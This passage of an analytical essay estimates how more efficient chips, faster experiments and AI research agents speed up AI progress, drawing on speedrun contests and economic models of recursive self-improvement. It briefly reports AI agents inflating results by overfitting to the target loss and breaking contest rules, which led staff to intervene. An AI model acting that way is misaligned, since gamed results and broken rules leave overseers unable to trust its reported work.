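Suppose the five-day experiment always uses the same fraction of the largest training run's compute, which grows 4.5× a year. The next table shows how long the experiment would take a year later. The last row uses the growth of OpenAI's whole fleet, about 4.1× a year from 2023 to 2025.

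| | FLOP per experiment | Growth in computing capacity | Days per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same experiment, fixed power | 10²³ | 1.4× | 3.6 |
| Growing experiment, fixed power | 4.5 × 10²³ | 1.4× | 16 |
| Growing experiment, growing fleet | 4.5 × 10²³ | 4.1× | 5.5 |

Better chips alone cannot keep up with experiments that grow this fast. Even a fleet that grows as quickly as OpenAI's only keeps the time per experiment roughly constant, if each experiment gets the same share of the fleet.

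Small experiments remain useful if their results carry over to larger models. In their post, Gundlach's team found that the speedrun's methods helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters almost as much as they helped the contest's model with 124 million. Jordan has said that some of the methods probably will not scale, and some only suit a run this short.

### Delays outside training

Training is only part of the time between an idea and a result. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with two for writing and debugging code, five for the training run, and three for checking and discussing the result. Doubling the training speed shortens the cycle to 7.5 days, so research goes only 1.33 times as fast.

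Evaluation can become the longest part of an experiment once training is fast. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar contest for models that work with databases. The record of 305.6 seconds included 122.7 seconds of training and 183.0 seconds of evaluation. Doubling the training speed alone would shorten the total by only 20%.

Measuring a small gain also takes many runs. djdumpling and two fellow students at Yale tried a couple of dozen ideas, and about a third failed in a single test. The students usually ran the rest eight times, because random variation between runs was as large as many of the effects they were looking for. Several ideas had bugs in their first versions, which made the results hard to interpret. Others sped up training but forced the software to recompile its code, which took more time than they saved. The one successful idea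 cut 0.55 seconds from an 80-second run.

METR (2026) later studied the contest and interviewed two people who had contributed 25 records between them. Most of their time went into ideas that failed. They reported spending 5 to 40 hours on each of six records, about 140 hours in total, for a combined improvement of 9.8%. Each person had spent only $3,000–4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and one said that ideas had limited progress more than compute had. Compute is bound to look less important in a contest with runs of under two minutes than it is at a laboratory where one test takes days.

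Published evidence on queues inside leading laboratories is scarce. Denain and Wu did not measure how long failed jobs and debugging leave research hardware idle. METR's tests with AI agents give some idea of how much waiting for chips slows work. When METR replaced a single eight-GPU machine with four that the agents could use in parallel, the agents waited less between experiments and used up their budget for model calls about twice as fast.

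### What AI agents had shortened by 2026

AI agents have shortened coding more clearly than the rest of the cycle. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Workers' own estimates of their productivity gains are smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey and about 4 times at Anthropic. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, but one would expect such a gap if other steps had improved less.

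Agents can also find bugs that people miss. An AI system called Station found that the speedrun's compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings for months. Another system, *Aster* (2026), cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in only eight iterations by making the code use memory more efficiently.

Longer autonomous runs were less efficient. METR gave agents up to five days and $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. Experiments made up roughly 70–90% of the cost in most runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. METR estimates that a person would need 24 hours of work to match the first gain and 16 to match the second. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them small adjustments to the same few settings.

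People still had to check the results. Some apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs, and others worked only because the agent had fitted the program too closely to the target loss. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to accept, but these accounted for only 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5.

Agents need less supervision while experiments are running. In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect had agents carry out about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Its staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing, but also when an agent broke the rules or spent too long on one method. They later gave much of the checking to another agent.

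Newer models have done much better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* measures how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each of 18 models closed in the same contest. GPT-5.5 closed 8%, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. Fable 5 took 8.7 days to get that far, and its scores imply it had closed about 41% after the first day.

If agents made coding eight times as fast in the ten-day cycle above, and chips halved the run time, the cycle would take 0.25 + 2.5 + 3 = 5.75 days. Research would go 1.7 times as fast, and checking and discussing the result would take more than half of the shortened cycle.

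## A 2026 model of AI progress: from cheaper compute to more capable systems

Better chips speed up AI progress only if the extra computing leads to more capable systems. Cunningham and colleagues modelled that connection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, to find out whether AI that helps with AI research could make progress accelerate by itself. Their numbers can also be used to roughly estimate the capability gained from more efficient chips.

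### How the model works

In the model, research effort depends on researchers, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI research assistants. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, which, together with training compute, determines capability. More capable AI is more useful to researchers, so capability also increases research effort.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale so that researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

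Each link in the model has an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input grows by 1% and the others stay the same. ECI scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI. They estimate its elasticity to training compute at about 6.5, which means

**ECI points gained = 6.5 × ln(growth factor of training compute)**

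Doubling training compute therefore adds about 4.5 points.

| Link | Elasticity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute → capability | 6.5 | Scores and training compute of past models |
| Algorithmic efficiency → capability | 6.5 | Assumed to have the same effect as training compute |
| Research effort → algorithmic efficiency | 1 (long run) | Both roughly tripled each year |
| Experiment compute → research effort | Its share of research spending | Not known precisely |
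| Inference compute → research effort | Its share of research spending | No public data |
| Capability → research effort | About 0.09 | Rough estimate from a staff survey |

The long-run elasticity of 1 is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. According to a 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency was tripling each year, while research staff and experiment compute each grew about threefold, so the ratio is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

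### What a 40% gain in compute per watt adds

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed power supply and its chips become 40% more efficient each year. If utilisation and the length of its training runs stay the same, it can put 40% more compute into each run:

6.5 × ln 1.4 = 2.2 ECI points a year

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this would be about 16% of the trend.

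The laboratory can also run more experiments. If experiment compute makes up half of its research spending, 40% more of it raises research effort by a factor of 1.4^0.5 = 1.18. With a long-run elasticity of 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually ends up 18% higher than it would have been:

6.5 × ln 1.18 = 1.1 ECI points

This gain takes longer because researchers first have to turn the extra experiments into better algorithms. At the paper's growth rates, about half of the gain would arrive within eight months if researchers never duplicated each other's work, or in about 15 months if doubling research effort made discovery only 1.4 times as fast.

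Together, larger training runs and more experiments would add about 3.3 points a year, or 23% of the trend. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Points from training | Points from experiments | Total | Share of 14-point trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 23% |
| Efficiency grows 1.3× a year | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 18% |
| Efficiency grows 1.7× a year | 3.4 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 37% |
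| Experiments are 67% of research spending | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 26% |
| Experiments must grow with training runs | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 16% |
| Training runs do not grow | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 8% |
| Capability elasticity is 5.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 19% |
| Known algorithms are waiting for larger runs | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 | 31% |

These figures illustrate what the model implies and are not measurements. The 1.7× rate includes the gains from shorter number formats. In the fifth row, experiments add nothing because each needs 40% more compute, as in one version of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

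An elasticity of 5.4 fits the recent trend of 14 points a year better than 6.5 does. If training compute grows 4.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, an elasticity of 6.5 implies 6.5 × ln 13.5 = 17 points a year. The 6.5 could be too high because larger models also tend to be newer and use better algorithms, so comparing models by training compute may attribute gains from algorithms to compute.

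The last row uses an extreme case from the paper's appendix, in which an algorithm helps only after training runs reach the scale it needs. If better algorithms already exist and lack only that scale, 40% more training compute also raises algorithmic efficiency by 40%. Effective compute then rises by a factor of 1.4² = 1.96, and the gain doubles to 4.4 points. The main evidence for an effect of this kind is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

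### Did algorithms or compute drive recent gains?

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast, *AI in 2030*, called compute scaling "the key to AI progress". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to the post notes that the claim covers only most of the models, so Anthropic's largest could have used more.

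A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is small for a company of Anthropic's size. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, it would cost about $140 million, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of that money went to serving customers, but the gap still suggests that total computing capacity did not limit the size of most training runs. The 2.2 points from training are therefore what a laboratory could gain by using better chips for larger runs, not necessarily what Anthropic gained that way.

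Kaplan also published evidence from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that models with nearly the same pretraining loss differed widely on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
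| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Closing the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 would take about 30 times as much training compute at an elasticity of 6.5, if both indices use the same scale. GPT-4.5 improved much more in pretraining but gained only 10 points over GPT-4o.

These scores support Kaplan's claim that methods mattered a great deal, but they do not fully separate the effect of methods from that of compute. Reinforcement learning uses compute that pretraining loss does not reflect, and reasoning models use more inference compute per answer. Researchers also used compute to run the experiments behind these methods.

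The model gives another way to check the claim. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency ranging from 1.5× a year for pretraining small models to 10× for the whole process of building an AI model. Their calculation uses 3×, an estimate for pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the growth at about 6×.

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | ECI points from algorithms | Remainder of the 14-point trend |
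|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 6× | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| 10× | 15.0 | None |

At 3×, algorithms and training compute contribute about equally. Kaplan's description fits the higher rates, which include reinforcement learning and other improvements after pretraining. At 6×, the remaining 2.4 points match what a 40% annual increase in training compute would add. In that case, better chips could have supplied all of the compute growth, which accounts for only a sixth of the trend.

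Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called compute an important foundation of AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He also expects that progress could accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

### The falling cost of a given score

Another way to measure progress is to hold capability fixed and track its cost. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

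The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that Epoch AI found the cheapest model that could reach each score and counted all the tokens the model used. A low price per token therefore gives no unfair advantage to a model that needs very long answers.

Better chips explain only a small part of this fall. Epoch AI's figure for growth in computing performance per dollar is 49% a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, its share is

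ln 1.49 ÷ ln 13 = 16%

The other 84% is a factor of about 8.7 a year, which includes better algorithms, smaller models and lower profit margins. Compute per watt alone affects the price even less. Because electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost, a 40% gain in compute per watt lowers the total cost by only 3–4%.

Costs also fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, compared with 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, the 13-fold figure overstates technical progress. Companies may also train models specifically for well-known tests, and few customers switch to the cheapest model as often as the calculation assumes.

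Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Its own estimate, which uses open models and excludes hardware gains, works out to about 3.2-fold a year on PhD-level science questions.

### Longer reasoning and more agents

More efficient inference can raise capability without new training. A model can reason for longer, try several answers and choose the best, or use tools to check its work. A laboratory can also run more agents at once. If chips were 40% more efficient, the same power would let 100 agents each generate 14,000 tokens in the time they previously needed for 10,000, or let 140 agents generate 10,000 each.

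Cunningham and colleagues represent the work that AI systems contribute to research as

**effective AI labour = inference compute × capability^γ**

Here γ measures how well capability can replace quantity. Its range of 0.15 to 0.3 is derived from earlier research on the trade-off between training and inference. At those values, one extra ECI point increases AI labour as much as 16–35% more inference compute would. Conversely, 40% more inference compute is equivalent to between ln 1.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.1 and ln 1.4 ÷ 0.15 = 2.2 points. This conversion compares amounts of useful work and does not predict a benchmark score, so the 3.3-point total excludes it.

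Growth in AI labour could be much faster than growth in chip efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) combines an annual tenfold fall in inference costs with an annual 2.5-fold increase in computing capacity. If companies used both gains to run more copies of a model, the number could grow 25-fold a year. One check on the 2.5-fold figure multiplies a doubling of spending by a 1.35-fold gain in chip performance per dollar. On those numbers, better chips account for less than a tenth of the growth in copies on a logarithmic scale.

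Reasoning models arrived around the time that measured capability began to rise faster. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024, and noted that laboratories had also begun to rely more on reinforcement learning. The improvement does not seem to come only from spending more on each task. Redwood Research found that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every three months under several cost limits. However, AI may have succeeded mainly on the cheaper tasks of each length, which would make long tasks look more affordable than they are.

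More inference also brings diminishing returns. In METR's tests on the GPT-2 speedrun, agents found the easy improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 per 1% of speed-up, and its returns fell more slowly. Running more copies of an agent helps little once they have found the improvements that agent is capable of finding.

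### When progress could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in compute or human labour. In their model this happens when

**long-run return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × 6.5 > 1**

With a return of 1, each additional ECI point leads to at least one more if it raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. A 15% increase in effort eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient, which raises capability by about one point.

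The paper's estimate of the actual gain is about 9%. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Spreading the fourfold gain over those points gives

ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold.

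Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) examined what the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implied about productivity. If coding and other research work are hard to substitute for each other, researchers could be only 2.75 times as productive overall even if they coded at least 23 times as fast. That would lower the estimate to about 6% per point. Staff productivity also overstates the effect on research effort, which depends on compute too. If labour is half of research spending, a fourfold gain in productivity only doubles research effort, which is about 4% per point.

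Other uncertainties could put the estimate above the threshold. The 9% is an average, and newer models probably help more with research than older ones did. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year while research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold, and laboratories' use of AI for research has grown very quickly.

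Even below the threshold, feedback increases the effect of better chips. At 9% per point, one extra point leads to another 0.56, then 0.32 and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. The 3.3 points from a year's chip improvement would eventually become 7.5, or about 4.6 at 4% per point. Each round of feedback takes time, because a laboratory has to build and adopt a better model before the next round can begin.

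Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests the feedback has strengthened. METR reported in November 2026 that the company's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

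This does not show that progress would keep accelerating on a fixed amount of compute, since Anthropic's total spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. METR also cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quoted a response in which McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to pin down.

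Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities. AI could become very good at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at work whose results are hard to check. It could also run out of improvements to make in the areas where it helps most. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's potential speed can become at most twice as fast.

### Separating efficiency from capability

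In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a single measure of AI progress leaves out an important constraint, since quantity cannot always replace quality. If it could, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of inference compute on those tasks.

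Progress accelerates on fixed compute only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone let AI do its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks people still do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Tadepalli calculates two returns, both of which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

| | Calculation | Central value | 95% range |
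|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.92 ÷ 0.86 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

In both rows, 0.86 is the annual growth of research staff in logarithmic units. In the first row, 0.92 is the growth of algorithmic efficiency at a fixed level of performance. In the second row, 1.93 is the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, and 0.46 is the share of that growth due to better software. The 1.31 converts longer tasks into a larger share of research work, and 0.39 reflects how poorly one research task substitutes for another.

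Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli does not treat this as a 49% probability, because the inputs come from older and often conflicting data. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

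Better chips would increase the supply of AI labour in this model. If compute per watt rose 40% a year and the power supply stayed fixed, effective inference compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. This would speed up research but would not change the test, which holds physical compute fixed. The model also leaves out limits on experiment and training compute, so it may overestimate what AI labour could achieve alone.

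Cunningham and colleagues place recent progress below their threshold, whereas Tadepalli's central estimate is slightly above his. The difference is well within the uncertainty of both estimates. If algorithmic efficiency turns out to grow much faster than 3× a year, self-sustaining progress becomes more likely under both models.

### Forecasts of chip progress and AI-designed chips

The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumes that chips improve at a steady rate. It projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow about 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with better chips contributing a factor of about 1.35 and higher production about 1.65. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about 37% of the growth. Actual growth has been a little faster, with 8-bit capacity rising 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Mowshowitz judges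 that the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

AI could also speed up chip improvement, creating a second feedback loop. More capable AI would help engineers design more efficient chips, which would provide more compute for building the next AI. Google already uses an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange components on its TPUs. Cunningham and colleagues leave hardware research to future work, but their elasticity gives an idea of how strong this loop could be.

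Suppose that a new generation of chips takes 24 months, 15 to design and 9 to manufacture and test, and that efficiency grows 1.4× a year. Suppose also that 40% of that gain comes from better manufacturing processes, as Google estimated for its TPU v4, and that AI speeds up only the design work.

| Design time | Time per generation | Annual efficiency growth | Extra ECI points a year from training |
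|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 24 months | 1.40× | – |
| 7.5 months | 16.5 months | 1.53× | 0.6 |
| Near zero | 9 months | 1.96× | 2.2 |

Halving the design time would add only about 0.6 points a year, because manufacturing would take as long as before. Even nearly instant design would add no more than chip improvements already do. The example assumes that each new design brings as large a gain as the last, which becomes less likely as designers use up the easier improvements. Companies also work on several generations at once, so shortening the design stage might not bring releases forward by all the time saved.

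AI could improve manufacturing too, but factories would have to install and test new equipment before using a better process. Data centres would add another delay because they replace their chips gradually. A new training method, by contrast, can run on every compatible chip the company already has.
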